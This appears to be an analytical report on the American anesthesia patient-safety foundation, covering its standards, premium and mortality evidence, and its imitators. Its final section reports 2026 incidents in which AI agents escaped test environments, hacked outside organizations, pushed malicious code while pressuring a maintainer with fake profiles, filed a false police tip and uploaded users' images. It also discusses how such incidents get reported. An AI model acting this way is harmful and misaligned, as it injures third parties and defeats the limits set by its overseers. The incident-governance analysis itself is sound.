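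*Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) surveyed these agreements for the ASA. The first was in Massachusetts, where in 1987 the state insurance commissioner approved a deal between the anesthesiologists' society and the Joint Underwriting Association, the insurer that employed Cass. Anesthesiologists who followed the ASA standards and used pulse oximetry and capnography where appropriate received a discount of 15 or 20 percent, depending on the type of policy. The discount therefore required using monitors that the ASA still only encouraged. The insurer also lowered the specialty's risk rating, a multiplier applied to the premium of the lowest-risk doctors, from 5 to 3 in three steps. At the old rating the annual premium was $24,268. By July 1990 it was $17,219, and the discount reduced it to about $13,800.

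Other insurers used different amounts of pressure:

- In Texas the discount for following the ASA standards started at 6 percent in 1987 and grew to 25 percent.
- Kansas gave 25 percent, and Alabama gave 20 percent to anesthesiologists who used both new monitors and documented it.
- Louisiana's physician-owned insurer made pulse oximeters a requirement in 1990, after first leaving them optional.
- In Colorado the insurer only issued guidelines, with neither a requirement nor a discount, and reported fewer claims all the same.

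### What the falling premiums prove

Eichhorn reports that insurance premiums for Harvard's anesthesia faculty, himself included, fell 66 percent between 1986 and 1991. He argues that only fewer and less severe accidents can explain a drop this large, because actuaries would not lower premiums out of charity.

Some of the drop, however, had nothing to do with anesthesia. In 1989 Harvard's anesthesiologists paid 33 percent less for insurance than the year before. Writing for the insurer in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, Holzer (1989) explained that this reflected both a better rating for anesthesiologists and a cut for every specialty. Holzer, who had been on the foundation's first executive committee, was confident that the foundation and the ASA's members deserved credit for the trend, though he admitted that he had done no scientific analysis. The Joint Underwriting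 Association in Massachusetts also planned to cut its base rate for all physicians by 20 to 25 percent in 1991.

Improvement had also begun before the standards took effect. Wood (1986), in *Anesthesia Claims Decrease*, reported that anesthesiologists insured by St. Paul filed 39 percent more claims than the average physician in 1979 but only 4.7 percent more in 1985. On July 1, 1985, the company lowered anesthesiologists' rating from 5 to 4. Harvard's standards were taking effect that month, and the ASA's were more than a year away, so neither can have caused the change.

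The standards more plausibly explain why injuries became less severe. Wood noted in 1986 that anesthesia claims, though less frequent, were still often catastrophic. In 1989, Pierce's *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* compared St. Paul's figures with a national study from the 1970s. Anesthesia's share of the claims had not changed, but its share of the cost had fallen from about 11 percent to 3.6 percent. One would expect this if monitors were giving anesthetists time to prevent the worst injuries, though the two figures come from different groups of insured doctors. Pierce believed that standards and monitors were responsible "to a considerable extent" but acknowledged that others credited better training and better-qualified practitioners.

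The savings lasted. Medical Economics cited a 2005 *Wall Street Journal* report that anesthesiologists were paying less for malpractice insurance, adjusted for inflation, than they had 20 years earlier.

### New Jersey passes a law

Insurers in New Jersey were less helpful. Ervin Moss, an anesthesiologist who led the state society's work on standards, had colleagues who still used anesthesia machines from the early 1950s. In 1985 the society asked the state's two main insurers of anesthesiologists to write its standards into their policies, with penalties, but the insurers were reluctant and doubted that state law allowed it.

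Moss (1989) recounts in *New Jersey Enacts Anesthesia Standards* that the society turned to the state health department. When the department was slow to respond, someone suggested offering newspapers a story headlined "State Fails to Act on Anesthesia Safety Standards," and three officials came to see Moss. A series of accidents at one hospital then embarrassed the state, which had no figures on anesthesia deaths. The state hospital association complained about the cost of new equipment but eventually voted for the regulation.

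The rules, published in February 1989, required both pulse oximetry and capnography. Officials also added requirements that the anesthesiologists had not planned. The head of each anesthesia department had to be a board-certified specialist, with two exceptions, and hospitals had to notify the state within 24 hours of any death related to anesthesia. The society accepted the reporting rule, although many of its members protested. It persuaded the officials not to require computerized records, which it considered expensive and legally risky.

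The regulation also gave hospitals six months to install or order equipment with specified safety features, such as an interlock that prevents two anesthetic vapors from flowing at once. Ohmeda found that only five of the first 31 hospitals it surveyed would have met the standards. Ohmeda sold replacement machines, so it had an interest in a bad result, but a later count supports its finding. *The New Jersey Experience* (Moss, 1996) reports that hospitals had by then replaced about 250 of the 500 machines in use in the state. The new machines enforced part of the standard because their hardware prevented staff from breaking certain rules. Moss still expected some hospitals to resist the regulation, and he proposed fines, closing operating rooms and, as a last resort, publishing a list of offenders in the newspapers, as New York did with restaurants that failed inspection.

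Most states left monitoring standards to the profession. Accreditation filled part of the gap, because American hospitals commonly rely on the Joint Commission's approval to qualify for Medicare payments, and the commission expects them to monitor patients during anesthesia. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a 2001 federal evidence review by Islam and Auerbach, stated that the United States had no mandatory regulations on monitoring. It overlooked New Jersey's regulations, but it was right that virtually all anesthesiologists followed the ASA standards anyway.

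### Standards without proof

When the ASA adopted the standards, no one had shown that they would prevent injuries. Gravenstein had acknowledged in the first newsletter that readers would "search in vain for scientific evidence" for any of the lists. He expected the lists to gain acceptance anyway, because once respected experts had published one, critics would ask an anesthetist who ignored it whether following it could possibly hurt, and then whether it might help.

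In 1989 *Anesthesiology* ran Fredrick Orkin's editorial "Practice standards: the Midas touch or the emperor's new clothes?" immediately before Eichhorn's paper analyzing Harvard's accidents. Islam and Auerbach cite Orkin for the view that better knowledge, better training and safer drugs had helped patients as much as the standards had. If that is right, the ASA took credit for a decline that was already under way, as the early fall in St. Paul's claims also suggests.

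Eichhorn argues that a controlled trial was impossible because it would have been too large and because it would have been unethical to leave some patients unmonitored. The ethical objection is too broad, since researchers did randomly assign 20,802 surgical patients to have pulse oximetry or go without it. They reported in 1993 that deaths and complications did not differ between the two groups.

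The ASA can better defend its standards on cost. A rule that anesthetists must stay in the room and check blood pressure every five minutes is cheap and very unlikely to hurt anyone, so it needs less proof than a rule that every hospital must buy a new machine. The committee followed this reasoning in 1986 when it left the expensive monitors optional. By 1989 oximeters were common enough that requiring them cost most hospitals little, but the evidence that they saved lives had grown much less than their supply.

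### A rule that anyone could check

Anesthesia was also unusually well suited to monitoring standards. The most important things to monitor, such as oxygen in the gas supply, pressure in the breathing hose and carbon dioxide in the breath, were physical quantities. A single device could measure each one and sound an alarm at a set level. One person was responsible for watching them all and kept a written record, so a lawyer or an insurer could open the chart years later and see whether someone had taken the blood pressure every five minutes. Anesthesia records today commonly have a box to tick for the ASA monitors.

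The temperature requirement gave the most trouble. In 1986 the anesthetist had to take the patient's temperature only when a change was "intended, anticipated or suspected," which left the decision to the anesthetist's judgment. Eichhorn calls this the fuzziest of the requirements. New Jersey found it too weak and made temperature monitoring mandatory. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Anesthesia supplies and equipment; patient monitoring* now requires the anesthetist to monitor temperature continuously and record it at least every 15 minutes during general or major regional anesthesia lasting 45 minutes or more.

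Attention was harder to put into a rule. Eichhorn stresses that the standards were meant less to require devices than to end the old habit of glancing around every five minutes and then going back to the crossword puzzle. A chart can show that a monitor was on but not that anyone was looking at it. The pulse oximeter partly solved this, because its beep drops in pitch as the patient's oxygen falls, and an anesthetist can hear that without looking up. The ASA made oximetry mandatory and eventually also required that the tone and the low-oxygen alarm be audible to the anesthetist.

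## Whether the foundation made anesthesia safer, and whether copies of it worked

By 1990 most American anesthesiologists followed a written monitoring standard. Premise 5 is that harm falls as a result. Admirers of the specialty's record usually support this by citing a drop in anesthesia deaths from 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 200,000. After Pierce died in 2011, Becker's *Dr. Ellison Pierce, “Father of Modern Anesthesia-Safety Movement,” Dies at 82* repeated a *Boston Globe* report that his push for electronic monitoring had caused this drop in less than two years.

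At about 20 million anesthetics a year, such a drop would mean that annual deaths fell from 2,000 to 100. Nobody could have observed this, because the country had no system for counting anesthesia deaths.

### Where the two numbers came from

The claim gets much of its authority from *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. The report estimated that deaths fell from 2 per 10,000 anesthetics in the 1980s to about 1 per 200,000 to 300,000 by the time of writing. *Patient Safety It's in Our Heritage*, an article in the ASA's magazine, repeats these figures and lists the foundation among the causes of the decline. An article published by AORN (2005), the association of operating room nurses, opens with the later figure and discusses what made anesthesia a model for other specialties.

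Other papers give different figures for the same decline. *The Perioperative Surgical Home* (Vetter, Goeddel and colleagues, 2013) says the same institute recognized a fall from 1 death in 1,000 in 1940 to 1 in 15,000. *Pediatric Anesthesia Specialty Societies and Multi-Institutional Collaborations* (Walters, Kynes and colleagues, 2020) gives a fall from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 13,000 over 50 years. If the figure of 1 in 15,000 is right, the death rate in modern anesthesia is 13 times the rate in the popular claim.

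Robert Lagasse, an anesthesiologist at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, looked for the studies behind the institute's figures. Lagasse (2002) noted in *Anesthesia safety* that the institute's reference did not identify any. He searched the literature from 1966 to 2000 and found only one rate as low as 1 in 200,000, from a series of about a million anesthetics at Harvard's hospitals that Eichhorn published in 1989.

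Eichhorn counted a death only if it happened during surgery, the patient was in one of the two healthiest grades on the ASA's scale, someone had reported the case to Harvard's insurer, and anesthesia was the sole cause. Five deaths met all four criteria.

The earlier figure of 1 in 10,000 has no clear origin. It is the optimistic end of the range that Pierce called a common belief in 1986. It is also close to the rate of about 1 in 12,000 that Keenan and Boyan found in Virginia, but they included very sick patients, most of whom Eichhorn's definition would have excluded. Two of the healthier patients died there. Even if that group received only half of the anesthetics, its death rate would be about 1 in 40,000, though two deaths are too few to say much more.

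The popular claim is also wrong about the dates, because the number people cite as the result of the safety campaign comes mostly from the years before it. The Harvard series ran from 1976 to 1988, and about three quarters of the anesthetics came before Harvard adopted its monitoring standards in mid-1985, when the foundation did not yet exist.

### How the definition changes the rate

Lagasse also reported his own data from two university hospital networks between 1992 and 1999. Patients there received 184,472 anesthetics, and 347 died within two days, or one death for every 532 anesthetics. Committees of anesthesiologists met monthly to review each death and decide whether an error by the anesthesia staff had contributed.

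They found such an error in 14 deaths, or 1 in about 13,000 anesthetics. It made a major contribution in only four, or 1 in 46,000. Three of the 14 deaths led to legal action within a year, or 1 in 61,000. Only one of those three patients had been in the healthier grades, a rate of 1 in 127,000 healthier patients. The same hospitals therefore look almost ten times safer under one reasonable definition than under another. Lagasse's narrowest count, which includes only deaths of healthier patients that led to legal action, is also the one most like Eichhorn's.

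Lagasse then collected 23 published rates of anesthesia-related death and plotted them on a control chart, a tool factories use to tell a real change from ordinary variation. The rates ranged from 1 in 1,388 to 1 in 85,708. He concluded that mortality had been fairly stable for decades and that the evidence did not support the reported decline.

He was right about the popular claim, but he may have overstated his case about mortality itself, because three things could have hidden a real decline. He left out some of the oldest studies because his database did not reach back that far, and he acknowledged that they suggested improvement. Surgical patients also became older and sicker over these years. His own departments required staff to report deaths and did not punish them for it, so they probably found errors that earlier researchers had missed.

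### National and later counts

Earlier American researchers had relied on data from individual hospitals. In 2009 the epidemiologist Guohua Li and four colleagues published a national count based on death certificates from 1999 through 2005. They identified 46 diagnostic codes specific to anesthesia and found 2,211 deaths with at least one of those codes, or about 316 a year. The rate was 8.2 deaths per million hospital surgical discharges, or 1 in 122,000. Anesthesia was the underlying cause in only 241 of the deaths. Counting only those would give a rate of roughly 1 in 1.1 million.

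These figures could be off in either direction. A death is counted only if a doctor writes anesthesia on the death certificate, and few would have done so for the mixed cases that made up most of Lagasse's 14. But the discharge figures cover only people who stayed in the hospital, so they leave out many day-surgery patients and make the rate look higher. Certificates also don't record how many operations surgeons performed, a limitation that *Mortality attributed to complications of surgical operations in the United States*, which follows deaths through 2024, still reports.

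Two hospitals abroad have reported no anesthesia-related deaths. In *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, Pignaton, Braz and colleagues (2016) reviewed 55,002 anesthetics given at a Brazilian teaching hospital between 2005 and 2012. They attributed none of the 88 deaths in the operating or recovery room to anesthesia, even in part. The same hospital had earlier reported 1.12 anesthesia-related deaths per 10,000 anesthetics, a rate that would have produced about six deaths in this series. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, but the risk did not fall to zero, although the paper reports a margin of error of zero. A hospital with a true rate of 1 in 18,000 would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no deaths in a series that long.

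A Japanese university hospital gave 46,378 anesthetics in ten years. *Perianesthetic death* reports no anesthesia-related deaths there, but ten deaths to which anesthesia contributed, or about 1 in 4,600. A writer could cite the first count as proof that anesthesia no longer kills anyone, or use the second to rank the hospital among the more dangerous in the modern literature.

| Count | What counted as an anesthetic death | Rate |
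|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 1976–1988 | Death during surgery of a healthier patient, due solely to anesthesia and known to the insurer | 1 in 200,000 |
| Lagasse, 1992–1999 | Death within two days, with an error by anesthesia staff contributing | 1 in 13,000 |
| Li's team, United States, 1999–2005 | Any death certificate with an anesthesia code | 1 in 122,000 surgical discharges |
| Pignaton and colleagues, Brazil, 2005–2012 | Death in the operating or recovery room, due wholly or partly to anesthesia | None in 55,002 |
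| *Perianesthetic death*, Japan | Anesthesia contributed to the death | 1 in 4,600 |

The best evidence of a decline is a 2012 meta-analysis in *The Lancet* by Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues, which applied one definition of anesthetic death to many studies covering more than 21 million anesthetics. Deaths due solely to anesthesia fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 per million in the 1970s and 1980s, and to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. Patients became sicker over that time, so care probably improved more than the fall in deaths indicates. But most of the fall came before the 1990s, and the foundation did not exist until the last few years of the 1980s.

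The founders claimed less than their admirers did. In *Let No Patient be Harmed by Anesthesia*, Gravenstein (1999) wrote that mortality was at least ten times lower than in the 1950s, but left open whether the safety measures he listed were the reason. He estimated from Australian data that anesthesia still killed between 200 and 1,100 Americans a year. In APSF's *What is the Incidence and Common Cause of Anesthetic Death in 2014?*, a doctor answering a reader's question estimated that clearly preventable deaths occurred "a handful of times per million cases."

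### Eleven accidents at Harvard

Eichhorn's series is also the main evidence that monitoring standards reduced accidents. He counted 11 major accidents due solely to anesthesia in about 1,001,000 anesthetics. According to Islam and Auerbach, reviewers judged eight of them preventable, because the patient was not getting enough air or oxygen.

Ten of the 11 accidents happened in the roughly 757,000 anesthetics given before the standards, a rate of 1 in 75,700. One happened in the roughly 244,000 given afterward, so the accident rate seems to have fallen by more than two thirds. But the old rate would have produced only about three accidents in the later period, so the apparent benefit of the standards is about two fewer accidents.

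If the standards had no effect and the 11 accidents were scattered at random over all the anesthetics, each accident would have had a 24 percent chance of falling in the later period. The chance that at most one did so would be 21 percent. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5 percent before they rule out luck. Even with none of the accidents after 1985, Harvard would have only barely met that threshold.

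The death rate is just as uncertain, because it is based on only five deaths in a million anesthetics. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 86,000 to 1 in 620,000.

The "before" period also included the accidents that had prompted Harvard's committee to write the standards. A hospital system that changes its rules after an unusually bad period will usually see fewer accidents afterward, whatever the new rules are. Eichhorn may also have missed some accidents from the last years of the series because they had not yet reached the insurer.

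### The trial of 20,802 patients

The Danish anesthesiologist Jakob Moller led a randomized trial of pulse oximetry, published in 1993, that avoided these problems. Its coauthors included Cooper and Gravenstein, two of the foundation's founders, so people who had promoted the device also helped test it.

The staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in the half of the patients who had an oximeter. But the two groups did not differ in deaths or complications, and about 1 percent of each group died in the hospital. Most of the anesthesiologists said they felt more secure with an oximeter.

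Defenders of monitoring correctly reply that the trial was too small to detect the benefit they expected. If anesthesia kills 1 patient in 10,000, it would be expected to kill about one of the roughly 10,000 patients without an oximeter. Even a monitor that prevented every anesthetic death would have saved about one life, a difference too small to detect among the 200 or so deaths from other causes.

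To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 1 death in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, researchers would need about 470,000 patients in each group. Detecting a halving from 1 in 100,000 would take ten times as many. Islam and Auerbach concluded that an adequate trial might not be feasible, and that future trials would probably have to give the standard monitors to every patient.

A benefit too small to detect in a trial could still matter. At 20 million anesthetics a year, halving a death rate of 1 in 10,000 would save about 1,000 American lives annually. The defenders' reply explains why the trial could not find a benefit, but it is not evidence that there was one.

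The trial is better evidence against the broader claim that oximeters prevent many ordinary complications, such as heart attacks and pneumonia, because 20,802 patients should have been enough to detect such an effect. The case for the oximeter rests on rare disasters, such as a loose hose or a misplaced tube.

### Malpractice claims after the monitors arrived

Claims include many of these rare disasters, so they offer another way to look for an effect. In 2006 Cheney and four colleagues examined 6,894 claims in the ASA's database for injuries between 1975 and 2000 to find what share involved death or permanent brain damage.

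The odds that a claim involved one of these injuries fell by about 5 percent a year. Anesthetists had used the new monitors in 6 percent of the claims from 1985 and 70 percent of those from 1989. But the decline had started a decade earlier and continued at about the same pace while the monitors spread, and Cheney's team concluded that it seemed unrelated to them.

The kinds of accidents in the claims did change. After 1986, breathing accidents accounted for a shrinking share of the deaths and brain damage, and heart and circulation problems for a growing share. By 1992 the two shares were about equal. One would expect this if oximeters and capnographs were catching breathing accidents in time, and it is the best evidence the claims provide that these monitors worked.

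These figures are shares of claims, not rates per anesthetic. The share involving death could fall because fewer patients died or because more patients sued over minor injuries such as a sore back. Cheney's team could not tell these explanations apart.

### What else changed

Anesthesia changed in many ways between 1980 and 2000. In its response to *To Err Is Human*, APSF (2000) itself credited new drugs, better monitors, improved training and safer equipment. Propofol, a drug that wears off quickly, and the laryngeal mask, which keeps the airway open without a tube in the windpipe, reached American operating rooms around 1990. Gravenstein observed that a "divine anesthetist" who never made a mistake would need hardly any of the safety features that manufacturers had built into their machines. Companies had introduced many of these features without urging from doctors.

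In the years when the Brazilian hospital's count of anesthetic deaths fell to zero, the hospital installed new anesthesia machines and gas monitors, but it also hired more anesthesiologists and added intensive care beds, so nobody could tell which change had saved the six patients.

Anesthesia has become safer, probably by a factor of about ten since the 1950s, although the evidence doesn't support a twentyfold improvement in the 1980s. Monitoring probably reduced breathing accidents, which reviewers had mostly judged preventable and which made up a shrinking share of the worst injuries in the claims. But no one has measured how many lives the monitors saved, and much of the improvement came before them.

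The evidence that the foundation made anesthesia safer is weaker still. It would have to show that monitors, safer machines or better training arrived sooner because of the foundation's newsletters, grants and meetings. APSF claims that the attention it brought to safety encouraged anesthesiologists to try new ideas and accept them. It reports that the ASA's annual meeting went from almost no discussion of patient safety to 50 to 100 research abstracts on it each year. It also argues that simulation research would have had trouble finding its first funding elsewhere. These are real effects on research and attention, but they don't show that the foundation made anesthesia safer.

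New South Wales and Cape Town offer a rough comparison. Anesthetists there were keeping long-term counts of deaths by the 1960s, and the rate among fit patients fell from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. This happened without a foundation like the American one, though both places had committees or researchers who studied the deaths. Nobody appears to have compared how quickly countries with and without such a foundation adopted monitors.

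The foundation has since turned to other dangers. Its annual conferences concentrated on anesthesia itself until 2014, while studies increasingly found that the wider period around surgery was the main source of deaths and complications (Warner and Cole). *40 Years of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation* (Eichhorn, 2025) describes the same shift. This suggests that the foundation's leaders believed their original problem had become small, but it also makes deaths from anesthesia alone a poor measure of their work now.

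### The National Patient Safety Foundation

In 2000 APSF called its approach a model that federal agencies, hospitals and other specialties "can and should" adopt. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' organization, had already created the most direct copy, shortly after losing a fight in Congress to limit malpractice suits. Martin Hatlie, one of the AMA's lawyers, had been impressed by what Pierce and Cooper had built and wanted a similar body for all of medicine.

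At a conference on medical error in late 1996, three AMA trustees announced on the spot that the association was founding an independent National Patient Safety Foundation. The full AMA board had not approved it, and many board members doubted that the AMA should get involved with medical errors or share control with other organizations. The three trustees needed seven months and six board meetings to persuade them.

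The new foundation was well funded at first. The AMA gave $1 million over three years, along with offices and staff. The manufacturer 3M and the insurer CNA HealthPro each gave $1 million, and the drug company Schering-Plough gave $500,000. The board had 40 directors from medicine, industry, insurance and consumer groups. Pierce sat on the executive committee, and Cooper ran the research grants, as he did for the anesthesia foundation.

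The AMA's control soon became a problem. In the summer of 1997 the AMA agreed to endorse Sunbeam's household appliances for a fee. Its members revolted, and it eventually paid Sunbeam $9.9 million to get out of the contract. The safety foundation had nothing to do with the deal, but its donors began to urge it to distance itself from the AMA. Staff turnover was high, and the directors allied with the AMA thought the board should not interfere with the chief executive.

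In 2004 the board voted to separate from the AMA, which withdrew all its funding, including a research fund meant to be permanent. The foundation moved temporarily to cheap space in a museum in western Massachusetts and began to rely on membership programs, certificates, and exhibitor fees from its annual meeting.

It ran a library of research on medical error, gave patients' families a formal role, started Patient Safety Awareness Week, and created a professional certificate that 1,100 people earned in its first four years. Hospitals widely used its 2015 guide to analyzing the causes of accidents. Its early leaders credit it with starting the national patient safety movement. That is plausible, but as hard to test as the anesthesia foundation's claim.

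The National Patient Safety Foundation never found stable income. None of its original donors would commit to paying every year, and in 2017, after about 20 years as a separate organization, it merged with the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a larger nonprofit that could support it.

The copy had the same mixed board, research grants and newsletter, but it lacked the independence that Pierce had wanted, since the AMA housed and staffed it. The anesthesia foundation also had close ties to the ASA, so the difference was one of degree. But the ASA still gives money to the anesthesia foundation, whereas the AMA stopped funding the copy when it left the AMA.

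Ohmeda and Nellcor sold equipment to anesthesiologists, so they had a lasting reason to support the anesthesia foundation's newsletter, which every anesthesiologist received. A company like 3M had no comparable reason to pay for safety across all of medicine. The national foundation also had to cover many kinds of medical error, including wrong drugs, infections, falls and missed diagnoses, and the people who could prevent one of these often had nothing to do with the others.

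### The Australian foundation and later efforts

William Runciman, an anesthetist in Adelaide, led the formation of the Australian Patient Safety Foundation in the late 1980s. Its main project, the Australian Incident Monitoring Study, collected anonymous reports from anesthetists about accidents and near misses, which the American foundation had avoided doing.

By 1993 Runciman's group had analyzed the first 2,000 reports and published the results as a set of papers. One paper covered 1,256 incidents under general anesthesia. A monitor was the first to detect the trouble in about half of them, and the pulse oximeter and the capnograph together accounted for about half of those detections. Islam and Auerbach gave this evidence little weight because the reports had no comparison group. Where a monitor detected the problem first, the anesthetist might also have caught it without one. Even so,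 the reports showed how monitors worked in real emergencies. The American claims files could seldom show this, because they contained the cases in which monitors were missing or had failed to help.

Runciman's group extended the Australian anesthesia reporting system to health care generally and developed a classification meant to cover every kind of patient safety incident. The system's founders had begun with anonymous reporting, the task that proved hardest in the United States. Reporting was easier to extend to other fields than a foundation was, because a nurse on a ward could fill in much the same form as an anesthetist.

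No other American specialty appears to have built a similar lasting foundation. Specialties more often copied parts of its work, such as simulators. In 2014 a society of radiation oncologists and a society of medical physicists started a national reporting system for errors in radiation treatment. They had legal protection under the 2005 law on patient safety organizations, which did not exist when the anesthesia foundation was founded in 1985.

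Anesthesiologists have also led safety groups outside their own field. Ramsay was chairman of the Patient Safety Movement Foundation, which works on preventable deaths throughout hospitals, when he wrote *Lessons from the Anesthesiology Department Can Improve Patient Safety* (2023). The group does not appear to have modeled itself on the anesthesia foundation, but it has a similar tie to industry. Joe Kiani, who started it in 2012, also founded Masimo, a maker of pulse oximeters.

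## How incidents involving AI agents are reviewed

Nobody has yet built a copy of the foundation for AI, so testing premise 6, that an AI field resembles the specialty, means looking at what AI fields already do after something goes wrong. Developers of AI agents have had the most to deal with. During 2026 they disclosed that their agents had entered other organizations' computers, submitted forms to government offices and sent the police a false report. Most of this happened while companies were testing the agents, and nobody appears to have been physically injured.

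### How the incidents came to light

On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* describes how the models left OpenAI's test environment and entered Hugging Face's internal systems to cheat on the test. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. It also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. A group of House members pointed this out in a letter from Rep. Casar's office that asked Anthropic whether it would do the same.

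Anthropic had searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts, which record what a model did during a test, for similar cases. It reported on July 30 that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in three cases. In August, while gathering files for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth case from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

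The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found another case itself and reported it on August 4. In 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In an earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026), House members wrote that in the worst run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person in charge of it.

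Australia waited longer to learn that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The government heard in September, so OpenAI probably took about two months to notice the breach. OpenAI has since apologized and said it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

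In October Anthropic published a further set of cases that it considered much less severe. One began on July 18, when the company was sending its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to random websites to complete tasks. The model filled in the Philadelphia police department's tip form for an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The department's email system treated the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on September 28 while reading old test records, stopped the test that day, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable," while Anthropic said it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete.

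OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also disclosed that agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms 53 times.

| Incident | Who found it | How long disclosure took |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI confirmed its part five days later |
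| Anthropic's four test breaches | Anthropic, by searching its records | One from January became public in September |
| UK hacking exercise | The UK AI Security Institute | The institute reported it on August 4 |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | About a month from discovery to telling the government |
| Gemini's three hacks | Unclear | Nearly two months, after a reporter asked |
| False police tip | Anthropic | 81 days from the tip to telling the police |
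| Visa applications | Anthropic | The first was in May; Anthropic published the case in October |

These delays are short compared with anesthesia's. A malpractice claim takes about five years to reach researchers, and almost five years passed between the first carbon monoxide poisoning in Atlanta and the case that Duke's doctors noticed. But the anesthetists had no record that would have revealed the poisoning. Anthropic had a complete record of the police tip from the moment the model sent it, but 72 of the 81 days passed before anyone at the company read it.

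### Where a developer can report

A developer that finds such a case can now send it to several places, though most are new or voluntary. On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly issued guidance on responding to incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* lists ten voluntary practices, from limiting what an agent can reach to notifying the government and informing the public. It uses "super intelligence" throughout because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence."

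The agencies define a control incident as a significant, "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaches limits its operator set to define the task or to keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident. A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

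A control incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company. An anesthetist would call an error that hurt nobody a near miss, but the federal definition counts it as a full incident if the agent exceeded its operator's limits. This broader definition makes sense for agents because a limit that fails harmlessly in a test may fail again when more is at stake. Its weakness is that the operator's limits can be "implicit," so the company that made the mistake also has a large say in what they were.

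The White House set up a second channel for reporting incidents. After Anthropic's October disclosures, its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Since no federal law clearly requires such reports, the demand seems to rest on the administration's influence over the companies.

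State laws are binding but narrow. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
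- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

State officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. Nobody died or was hurt, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident. The second kind involves a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A break-in at one company fell far short of that. The last kind is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed, but it concerns a model deceiving its developer, and the victim here was another company.

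The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, but it remains unclear whether the Act required it to. The European Commission has stated in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation.

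| Rule | What a developer reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' guidance | Control incidents and near misses | None | Voluntary |
| White House task force | Incidents involving a developer's models | "Immediately" | Process being designed |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, by California's definition | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
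| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force; scope disputed |

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition, so the state laws would probably have collected none of the year's cases. The EU's AI Office did receive a report on the Hugging Face breach. The voluntary federal system would have covered most of the cases, but it did not exist until October.

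### The visa applications, read as a claims reviewer would read them

The Closed Claims reviewers filled in the same form for every malpractice file. Most of the form's questions, from the sequence of events to the payment, also apply to one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October.

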